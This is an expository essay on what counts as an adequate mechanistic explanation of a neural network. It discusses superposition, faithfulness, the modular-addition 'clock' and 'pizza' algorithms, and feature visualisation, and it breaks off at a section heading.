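# What counts as an adequate explanation of an AI model's internal mechanisms

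## What it means to explain a model's internal mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal steps that cause its outputs. Researchers disagree, partly over words, about when they have succeeded. Suppose two researchers study a small network that takes a row of brackets and returns whether every opening bracket has a partner. One draws a diagram of a counter that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one. A colleague can follow the diagram in a minute, but on some rows it gives a different answer from the network. The other researcher writes forty pages of inequalities that guarantee the network is right on at least nine rows in ten. A computer has checked every line, but nobody, including the author, can picture what the network is doing. Some researchers would say that only the diagram explains anything.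 Others would prefer the inequalities because, unlike the diagram, they are entirely true of the network.

A neural network is a long calculation. Numbers go in (the pixels of an image, or a coded piece of text), pass through a series of layers, and come out as numbers that represent an answer, such as a probability for each possible next word. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a fixed set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The weights are the same for every input, while the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes, depend on the input. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them slightly, over very many examples, to give better outputs. The finished network may play Go better than any person, although nobody wrote down the method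 it uses.

Each position in a layer is a neuron, and early researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one thing, such as a vertical edge in an image. That hope mostly failed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), describes how researchers kept finding neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more properties than it has neurons, provided that few of those properties are present at any one time.

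A small example shows how a network can represent more properties than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its activations are a point in a plane, and the network must represent three properties, A, B and C. It can give each property its own direction, 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). When only B is present, a later layer that measures along B's direction gets 1. Along the directions of A and C it gets −0.5, which the network's activation function turns into zero. Two neurons can therefore represent three properties, as long as the properties rarely occur together (if all three do, their directions cancel and both activations are zero). The first neuron's activation changes for all three properties, and the second's rises for B and falls for C, so neither neuron represents a single property. Real layers have thousands of neurons,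 and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

Researchers call these represented properties features, but they use the word loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that some use it to mean a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge, while others use it to mean whatever represents that property inside the network. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the property and to say that the network represents it as a direction in activation space.

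The usual tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations at some layer, the second network looks for a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a direction in the dictionary, each z is the strength of that direction in x, and training pushes almost all of the z's to zero. A researcher then collects the inputs on which one particular z is large and guesses what they have in common. The sum is only approximate, and the error costs something. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers put a dictionary of 16 million entries into GPT-4 and fed the rewritten activations back into the model. It then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget. A bigger dictionary shrinks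 the error, but in the limit it has one entry for every data point, which is a list of the data and explains nothing.

A sparse autoencoder also doesn't show what the network does with the features it represents. To find out, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out the usual theory, in which a claim to have found a circuit pairs groups of parts in the network with the variables of a simpler program. Researchers test the claim by overwriting the activations in one group. If the claim is correct, the rest of the network should change in the way the program changes when someone alters the matching variable.

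### Why the weights are not enough

Unlike biologists, people who study neural networks have every weight, can compute every activation to whatever precision they like, and can rerun any experiment exactly. They can therefore always explain an output by listing, in order, every operation the network performs on the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the straightforward explanation. It is accurate, and for a network f and an input x it even amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. But someone who wanted to know why a language model had recommended a certain share would get billions of lines of arithmetic and would still not understand the reason.

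One thing wrong with it is that each such record covers a single input and is no help with the next one. The other is length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi lean on a link that philosophers have drawn between understanding and compression: a person who understands a pendulum can replace a long table of its positions with one equation and a starting point. The straightforward explanation compresses nothing. (Compression alone won't do either. A zip file is shorter than the document inside it, and nobody understands the document better for having zipped it.)

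In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a machine that processes information, and they help show what the straightforward explanation lacks. Take a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The computational level covers what the program is for, which is to return that total. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and the form in which it holds the numbers. The implementation level covers how the hardware carries out those steps. For a neural network, people know essentially everything at the implementation level, and the straightforward explanation is entirely at that level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations at the computational and algorithmic levels, detailed enough that one could write them as a program and run it.

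Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) note in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that in physics, too, a simulation built from fully detailed microphysics can leave the shapes of galaxies unexplained, and that physicists then write separate, coarser theories to explain them.

### Same outputs, different steps

An explanation can be wrong at the algorithmic level without anybody noticing. For example, a program can add up the numbers from 1 to n in at least two ways. It can keep a running total (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on) until it has added n, or it can multiply n by n + 1 and halve the result. For n = 99, both methods return 4,950, but only the second computes 9,900 along the way.

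The difference between the two programs matters on a machine that cannot store a number above 9,999. Both give correct answers for every n up to 99. At n = 100, the formula program fails because it has to store 10,100, while the running-total program keeps giving correct answers up to n = 140. Someone who explained the running-total program by the formula and checked the explanation on the first 99 cases would find no errors, but would wrongly predict that the program fails at n = 100.

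An explanation is behaviourally faithful to the degree that it predicts the model's outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the degree that its steps match the steps inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness layer by layer. For a given input, the explanation predicts a state sᵢ for each layer i, where the model's actual activations are xᵢ. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches its xᵢ.

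An explanation can match a network's answers but misdescribe how the network computes them. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a small network that learnt to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. People might do this by simple carrying, but the network used a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, which its investigators understood only in retrospect. An explanation based on carrying would have matched the network's answers but got every step wrong.

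Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that copes well with new inputs contains a single idealised explanation of its own behaviour, in terms of the structure it has learnt, and that the researcher's job is to extract it faithfully. They borrow an argument from the philosophy of science: if an explanation keeps predicting the activations correctly at layer after layer, including after interventions, it would be a miracle for it to be far from the truth. They also concede that the statistical tests researchers now run may be much too weak to support that conclusion. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network up. They compare networks to organisms, which biologists study as cells, organs and whole animals without any one level being the true mechanism. On their view, researchers should judge a division by what it lets them understand, predict and change.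 The two positions are closer than they sound, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and the precision those goals require. But they don't accept that an explanation can be good if its steps differ from the model's.

### Four conditions, and how little they settle

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also try to say which statements count as mechanistic explanations at all. They give four conditions, and the purpose of each is easiest to see in an example that fails it.

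The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it is about the network itself rather than the product built around it. A chatbot is a network plus a rule for choosing words from the network's probabilities, often with search tools and written-out reasoning added. Explaining the chatbot's answer by reading that written reasoning fails this condition because it explains the system.

An explanation must be ontic, meaning that it refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a clear sequence of causes but fails because there is no aether. An example from machine learning is more debatable. Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that some networks suddenly switch from memorising answers to using a general method because some circuits are more efficient than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this explanation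 can be seen as non-ontic because the efficiency is a hypothesised measure.

An explanation of a model's internal mechanisms must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it gives an unbroken chain of causes from start to finish. Consider the statement "The rod got longer because all metals expand when heated." This statement cites a law but leaves out the chain of causes. A causal-mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate harder, which widens the average gap between them, which lengthens the rod. Correlations are also inadequate, even when they predict well. For example, sorting a model's inputs into clusters and reporting the typical output for each will predict a fair amount without identifying any causes.

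And it must be falsifiable. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" fails because no weather could count against it.

The straightforward explanation meets all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say so, but they mark it down for its complexity, because simplicity is one of several further virtues they want in an explanation. The four conditions are therefore minimum requirements. They exclude many vague claims about networks, but they don't help settle the dispute about brackets, because none of them concerns what a person can picture or even follow. The same is true of the definition of understanding in the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

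### What people want when they want a picture

Somebody who complains that they can't picture an explanation may be making any of three complaints.

They may mean literally that there is nothing to look at. This is the least important of the three meanings, since almost anything can be drawn. A wiring diagram of a large network, with one line for each weight, is a drawing, but it only repeats the straightforward explanation in visual form.

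People who say they don't understand an explanation may mean that they can't run it in their head. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) provides the standard term for this. It calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the output. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, though human limits narrow it to within a few orders of magnitude. He also distinguishes between following the calculation for one case and holding the whole model in mind. A tree of yes-or-no questions with a million end points takes only about twenty questions for any one case, so a person can easily follow each case without ever holding the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore denies that decision trees and linear models are inherently interpretable, since a big enough one is harder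 to follow than a compact neural network.

A model can be simulatable without being shown as an image. For the 2020 paper *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, researchers measured simulatability by giving people formulas and scoring their answers to multiple-choice questions about the output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also counts short formulas, found by a computer search for expressions that fit the data, among the models meant to be simulatable. But simulatability is easily confused with ease of presentation. Lipton himself cites, as a version of simulatability, the idea that an interpretable model is one that can be readily presented to a user "with visual or textual artifacts". A person may still be unable to run a model that is easy to present.

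The third complaint is that the explanation uses concepts the person doesn't have. Picture a tree of three questions, neatly drawn, in which the first question is whether column 17 exceeds 0.3. Anybody can run it. If the columns are anonymous, nobody can say what it is about. Lipton has a separate term, decomposability, for models in which every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation ("all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150"), and he notes that anonymous inputs rule it out. Gambhir and colleagues draw a similar line in physics between understanding a model's structure and connecting it to what scientists already know. Some of the formulas that cosmologists use for the density of dark matter around galaxies are of this kind: they know the formula and how each parameter bends the curve, and they cannot explain why the curve has that shape. Familiar concepts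 don't guarantee that a person can run anything, either. "It recognises dogs partly by their fur" is in plain English and yields no output for any particular photograph. (Whether networks rely on concepts that people could never acquire is a further matter.)

### Formulas, and proofs that only a machine can check

These complaints are worth separating because they involve two distinctions, which the dispute tends to merge into a single choice between pictures that people understand and formal proofs that they don't. The first distinction is between picturable and symbolic explanations. A person can hold a picturable explanation in mind as an image, a diagram or a short story of parts acting on one another. A symbolic explanation is written as formulas, a program or a proof, which one can work with and check by rule. The second distinction is between explanations a person can grasp and those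 only a machine can check, and symbolic explanations can be of either kind.

Newton's law of gravity is symbolic and easy to grasp. The force between two masses is Gm₁m₂/r², and a reader who knows school algebra can see that doubling the distance r quarters the force, and that the force grows without limit as r approaches zero. Gambhir and colleagues remark that one can predict closed orbits from the form of the law alone, whatever the value of G. This law can also be drawn as a graph, but people can understand a formula without picturing it. The graph of a weighted sum of ten measurements is a flat surface in eleven dimensions, which nobody can draw, yet anyone who can read the weights can say how the result changes when the fourth measurement goes up by one. Intelligibility also depends on the person and their training, so a formula that a physicist understands at a glance may mean nothing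 to someone else.

The straightforward explanation of a large network is as symbolic as Newton's formulas, but only a machine could get through it. The objection that nobody can follow a proof therefore has real force against one with a billion lines, and Newton's success does little to answer it, since the objection never applied to formulas like his. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions given without reasons to zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers use to convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing about why. A person could have complete and justified confidence in a network on such grounds without understanding it at all.

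A machine-checked guarantee about a network can still reflect insight into its mechanism. One can prove how often a network is right by running it on every possible input, but that proof doesn't explain how the network works. One can also look for a proof that takes less computation to check because it uses facts about the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report a 2024 result by Jason Gross and colleagues that more faithful mechanistic explanations lead to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees. If that holds in general, the length of a proof is some evidence of how much its author knew about the mechanism, even if no reader can hold all of its steps in mind.

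## One small network explained as a picture and as a formula

The network that adds with waves instead of carrying digits has become a standard test case for explanations because it is tiny and we know what it is supposed to compute. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37.

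The network is a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. It represents each number as a list of 128 coordinates. An attention step combines the coordinates of the two numbers, in proportions that can depend on the numbers. A middle layer of 512 neurons then processes the result, and each neuron outputs zero in place of any negative value. A final set of weights turns the 512 outputs into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

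The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but most of the others wrong, so it had only memorised the answers. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get almost every unseen pair right too, a late jump that researchers call grokking. By then its weights had to contain some general method of adding.

### Turning a hand

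The method that Nanda and colleagues found works like a dial with the numbers placed around it. To add b to a, the hand starts at a and turns through b's angle, and the number where it stops is the answer. A hand that passes the top starts again from zero, so the wrap-around needs no separate rule.

To write this as a formula, let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30° on a 12-hour clock, and measure angles clockwise from the top. The number a then sits at height cos(wa) above the centre and at distance sin(wa) to the right of it. The network stores these two coordinates for each number and combines them into the coordinates of the sum, following two identities from school trigonometry:

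cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores every candidate answer c by how nearly c points the same way as the sum:

score(c) = cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270°, with height 0 and distance −1, and 5 is at 150°, with height −0.87 and distance 0.5. The identities give 9 + 5 a height of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a distance of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. That point is at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, which is opposite 2, gets −1.

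A single dial with 113 numbers would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from its neighbours, which would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several dials and adds up their scores. On a dial of frequency k, consecutive numbers are k/113 of a full turn apart, so each dial puts the numbers in a different order. Nanda and colleagues found five dials that mattered, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Suppose a candidate answer is too large by 8. On the dial with k = 14, it is right beside the correct answer and scores 0.998, but on the dial with k = 35, it is almost opposite and scores −0.99. If the five dials count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the correct answer gets 5.

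The evidence for the score formula is strong. Nanda and colleagues fitted it, with one adjustable weight per dial, to all 1.4 million scores the network can produce, and it accounted for 95 per cent of their variance. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the formula left out had been slightly worsening the network's performance. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher, while deleting everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent.

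The formula doesn't explain how the network computes cos(w(a+b)). The identities require products such as cos(wa) × cos(wb), but a neuron in the middle layer can only add its inputs with weights and set negative results to zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that most of these neurons behave as if they contained such products. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency captures over 85 per cent of the variance. They didn't show where the products come from, and the picture doesn't explain this either, since it assumes the turning.

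### Averaging instead of turning

Some networks place numbers on a circle but don't rotate anything. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply because its proportions depend on the input. In the other, they fixed the proportions so that attention could only add the two numbers' coordinates with equal weight. Both networks learnt to add and placed the numbers on circles.

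The network with fixed attention averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. To see what a midpoint has to do with a sum, write m for w(a+b)/2 and h for w(a−b)/2, so that wa = m + h and wb = m − h. The cosine identity gives

cos(wa) = cos m cos h − sin m sin h

cos(wb) = cos m cos h + sin m sin h

and adding the two lines gives

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2).

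The sines work the same way, with sin(w(a+b)/2) as the last factor. So the midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum (or exactly opposite), and its distance from the centre depends only on the difference between a and b.

For 9 and 5, half the sum is 7, and the midpoint is halfway from the centre to 7 o'clock. Doubling its angle from 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock again. The pair 1 and 1 has the same sum on the clock. Its midpoint is at 1 o'clock, and doubling that angle also gives 2 o'clock. Every pair that sums to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, and Zhong and colleagues call this method Pizza. They call the turning method Clock.

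The numbers 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) is cos 90°, which is zero. The midpoint of 8 and 2 is also the centre, although their sum is 10, not 12. Once a network has averaged the points, it can't distinguish the two pairs from that circle alone. Turning still works, since 270° + 90° is a full turn, which gives 12.

No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs nearly are, and those pairs produce a faint signal. Extra circles help because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the averaging network to one of its circles, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right, while the turning network got them all right.

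Averaging does suit a layer that can't multiply. The network still has to double the angle, but |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t, and two neurons are enough to make an absolute value (one passes x on when x is positive, the other passes on −x when x is negative). The final score is

score(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the turning network's formula times a factor that vanishes for opposite numbers.

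Zhong and colleagues used that factor as one way to tell the methods apart. For each network, they measured how much the score for the correct answer varies among pairs with the same difference between a and b, and divided that by how much it varies among all pairs. If a network uses averaging, the ratio should be low, because the difference should account for most of the variation. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

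They also compared how each score changes when a's point moves a little and when b's point moves by the same amount. The two effects are the same in an average, but they generally differ in a product, where the effect of moving a's point depends on where b's point is. The similarity between the two effects was 99 per cent in the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent in the other.

A person can picture averaging as easily as turning. But the numbers sit on a circle in both networks, so someone who saw the circle and thought of a clock would have had no reason to look further. Not every network puts the numbers on a circle, either. Zhong and colleagues trained many more transformers, varying their width and how far attention could respond to the input, and only 34 per cent of those with one layer passed a strict test for circles. Among those with two to four layers, the share was between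 6 and 12 per cent. Some networks put the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and the team did not work out how those networks add.

### What the middle layer does

Zhong and colleagues knew that the middle layer doubles the angle because they had run it on every pair and examined the outputs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how it does so. They took an averaging network of the same design, with 512 neurons in the middle layer, and found that each neuron works almost entirely on one frequency and has its own angle φ. The neuron's activation is proportional to cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ), with negative values set to zero. The neuron then raises or lowers the score of answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The neurons' output angles were very close to twice their input angles, and the angles φ were spread fairly evenly around the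 circle.

Adding up the neurons' contributions is therefore like measuring the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles, one per neuron. With infinitely many neurons the total would be an integral, and this integral has an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

Here φ runs once around the circle, and ReLU is the cut-off at zero. The right-hand side is the score the network must produce, and no neuron has to multiply its inputs together to produce it.

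An imaginary layer of eight neurons, with angles of 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, already comes close. For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, four of the eight have activations of zero. The other four together give the answer 2 a score of 0.62, where the integral gives 0.67. The answer 5 gets 0.03 instead of 0, and the answer 8 gets −0.62 instead of −0.67. (I.e. before multiplying by the factor for the difference between a and b, which is the same for all answers.)

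Yip and colleagues also used the integral to put a ceiling on the layer's error without running the layer on any input. They split ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to handle separately, and an absolute value. For the absolute value, the curve's slope is never more than 2 in either direction, so within any one rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's top by at most twice the distance from φ. Adding up these limits over all the neurons, with an allowance for angles that aren't exactly doubled, gives a single ceiling that holds for every a, b and c. For the network's four main frequencies, the ceilings were 0.70, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.48 times the average size of the integral, all below 1, the level at which a ceiling would have been worthless.

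Yip and colleagues then computed the actual errors by brute force and got 0.05, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03. The guarantee holds, but its bound is more than ten times the actual errors. They attribute this gap to what they still don't understand, mainly how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. The guarantee also covers only one layer's arithmetic, not how many sums the network gets right.

To see whether the first network was typical, the researchers trained 150 more from different random starts. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's main frequency was the same for its input and its output. Those 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82 per cent of them. The explanation therefore fits most networks of this design, but some add numbers in a way it doesn't cover.

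Yip and colleagues also found that a network's scores can be a poor guide to its mechanism. Their network averages, so its scores should follow the formula with the extra factor. But that formula explained only 86 per cent of the variance in the scores, while the plain turning formula explained 98 per cent.

The cause is that most neurons also respond faintly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)) to the scores. For 9 and 3 on the clock, −cos(w(a−b)) is −cos 180° = 1, so the extra term favours the right answer where averaging gives no signal. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such extra circles but thought they mattered little to the final predictions. With the extra term, the scores of a network that averages look like those of a network that turns.

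The formula for the scores therefore did not show the mechanism, just as the circle had not. It is behaviourally faithful, and the wrong formula scored best on that measure. A formula for the individual neurons revealed the mechanism, but it is much harder to picture than a clock or a pizza, although the rectangles help.

### Two explanations of the same network

Addition modulo 113 is one of many tasks that involve combining two operations from a group. A group is a collection of operations that one can carry out one after another and undo, such as the turns of a dial or the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. A network can learn to take two rearrangements and return the single one that has the same effect as doing both in order. In 2023, two teams gave conflicting explanations of how the same kind of network does this.

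Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the clock explanation. A matrix (a square table of numbers) can represent each operation in a group, so that multiplying two matrices combines their operations. On their account, the network looks up matrices for the two inputs and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adding up the diagonal. For turns of a dial this total is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock formula is a special case. They found two sets of matrices in the five-object network. For the more important set, the total is one less than the number of objects that end up where they began, and it is highest when the candidate is correct. Together the two sets explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores.

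*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) explains the network without matrix multiplication. In its account, each neuron tests a simple fact, such as whether two rearrangements, one after the other, move the object in place 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves that object to some intermediate place, and the second moves an object from some intermediate place to place 5. Each intermediate place has a number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) for one rearrangement and the opposite number for the other, and the neuron adds the two. The sum is zero exactly when the two intermediate places are the same, which is when the object gets from place 1 to place 5. There are 25 such facts (five starting places and five destinations), and together they identify any rearrangement.

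Stander and colleagues wrote that they had studied exactly the same set-up but reached "completely different conclusions". Ayonrinde and Jaburi open their paper on evaluating explanations with this case because both explanations looked valid and researchers had no agreed way to choose between them.

Stander and colleagues intervened on their networks' activations in several ways, and the results were consistent with their account. But these experiments didn't settle whether the account was correct. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network that they knew could not work as the account describes, and the results pointed in the same direction.

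Wu and colleagues looked more closely at the weights and found that the matrices act on a small set of arrows, which each rearrangement only shuffles. In a network trained on rearrangements of four objects, the arrows point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and the paper includes a drawing of one made directly from the weights. With five objects, there are five arrows evenly spaced in four dimensions, which can't be drawn but follow the same formula.

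Each neuron corresponds to a pair of arrows, so a complete set for five objects needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. It follows that the neurons' weights come from the entries of a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and take only a few distinct values, as Stander and colleagues observed. The two teams' findings about single neurons were therefore compatible. The teams disagreed about how the neurons work together, and neither explanation was complete. Networks also learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size, because the rarer set needs at least ten arrows and hence at least 100 neurons.

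Wu and colleagues then tested how much accuracy each explanation could guarantee. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network in which the explanation is exactly true, calculates the right answer's lead in that network, and calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must be right. Of 100 networks trained on five objects, the program based on the arrows guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45. It took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for running every input. A similar program based on the explanation by Stander and colleagues guaranteed 0 per cent for all 100.

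That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how someone translates the explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues concede that their program for the rival account may have been needlessly pessimistic. Their own guarantee was also zero for about half the networks. On inspection, many of those networks turned out to depart from the explanation, for example by leaving out some pairs of arrows, so in those cases the zero was informative. All 100 networks, including those that Wu and colleagues say they don't understand, had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported.

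Later work has looked for what these mechanisms share. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm for modular addition. It first reviews how much the known solutions differ. One-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and one-layer transformers use far fewer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometry in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The model receives its numbers as pictures and has to produce a picture of the sum. In the simplest version, where each number always has the same picture, the model turns the pictures into periodic features and combines them using the same identities as the clock.

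## The case for explanations that people can picture

The demand for explanations that people can picture comes largely from work on image networks, where researchers can often see what a neuron responds to. Its proponents think an explanation is complete only when someone can hold the mechanism in mind and reason with it. They want an explanation to identify parts with recognisable meanings and describe how those parts interact, so that a person can follow it at least a piece at a time, though few of them insist on a drawing.

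### Looking at neurons in an image network

One of their main tools is feature visualisation, which makes a picture of what a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) applied it to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A program starts with an image of random noise and calculates how a slight change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation. It then shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this process a few thousand times. Researchers build an image instead of collecting photographs so that they can separate what activates the neuron from what merely appears alongside it. For example, a neuron that responds to photographs of aeroplanes might be responding to the planes or to the sky behind them.

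Without further constraints, the program produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. Researchers therefore penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps to favour patterns that still activate the neuron after small changes. The images then become recognisable, though a single one can mislead. For one neuron, the image had two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had the program generate a varied set of images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. They concluded that the neuron responds mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

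Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, went on to study the connections between neurons in the same network, under its other name, InceptionV1. One neuron detects cars by combining signals from earlier neurons that respond to windows and wheels, with the windows in the upper part of its field and the wheels in the lower part. Other neurons respond to curves at a particular angle, and for these the researchers give seven kinds of evidence:

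- Feature visualisation produces curves.
- The photographs that activate the neurons most contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial images of curves activate them too, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect.
- If someone slowly rotates a photograph, one neuron's activation fades and that of the neuron for the next angle rises.
- The weights coming into a curve neuron are positive along the shape of a curve.
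- Later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve neurons' output.
- The researchers could set weights by hand, following their own explanation, and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared hand-built neurons with natural ones in detail and found that the hand-built ones approximate the natural ones across a range of angles and radii.

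### Predicting without calculating

The simplest argument for explanations that people can picture is that they help people predict roughly what a mechanism will do in a new case. Someone who knows that the car neuron responds to windows above wheels would expect it to respond weakly to an overturned car, without multiplying any weights. People who work with a model keep meeting cases nobody has calculated in advance, and a picture gives them quick expectations that they would otherwise lack.

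Research on data visualisation supports the first premise. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, writes that a good visualisation turns a taxing cognitive operation into a perceptual one. The *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) attributes the difference to people taking in the parts of an image in parallel but reading a formula in sequence. Its example is an ancient proof of Pythagoras's theorem, in which a square with sides of length a + b has a copy of a right-angled triangle with short sides a and b in each corner. This leaves a tilted square in the middle, whose sides are the triangle's long side, c. The picture shows at a glance that c² is the area of the big square minus the four triangles, whatever the triangle's proportions. The survey then completes the proof with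 a line of algebra, (a + b)² − 2ab = a² + b², so the picture shows what to calculate but doesn't quite replace the calculation.

*SketchXplain* (2026), which explains image classifiers by means of sketches, turns this into three requirements. A visual explanation should be simple, quick to understand and coherent, i.e. in line with the user's beliefs, evidence and hypotheses. (The demand for coherence carries a risk, since the user's beliefs may be wrong.)

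The argument is sound, but it supports any explanation that people can reason with in their heads, and pictures are one good way to provide that. Newton's law of gravity, for example, lets a physicist form expectations just as quickly as a picture would.

### Noticing what nobody was looking for

A better argument for pictures in particular is that researchers who look at them will find things they would have missed with measurements alone. A measurement captures only what somebody chose to measure, and in a young field people don't yet know which questions matter. An image shows many properties at once, including ones nobody thought to measure.

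Olah and colleagues describe neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine, busy detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth, blurry areas on the other. No one had predicted such neurons, and they confused the researchers at first. They seem to help the network find the edges of objects in front of an out-of-focus background. In art history, *Towards Open Computer Vision Methods* (2020) reports that feature visualisation revealed a heavy emphasis on drapery in a network that detects portraits. It adds that methods for marking the important regions of a given image can't reveal such features.

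An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, argues that summary statistics are riskier in young fields than in mature ones. Researchers in a young field have not yet agreed on which statistics to use or learned their pitfalls, so a number can hide the complexity they are trying to study. Olah and colleagues compare their work to early microscopy, which they say languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen, including the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result that did not depend on statistics.

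Calculations, like pictures, can lead to surprising discoveries. Yip and colleagues found out how misleading their network's scores were by fitting two formulas to them. But they needed to have both formulas in mind first, and someone who has no hypothesis yet is usually better off looking at a picture.

### Variables that mean something

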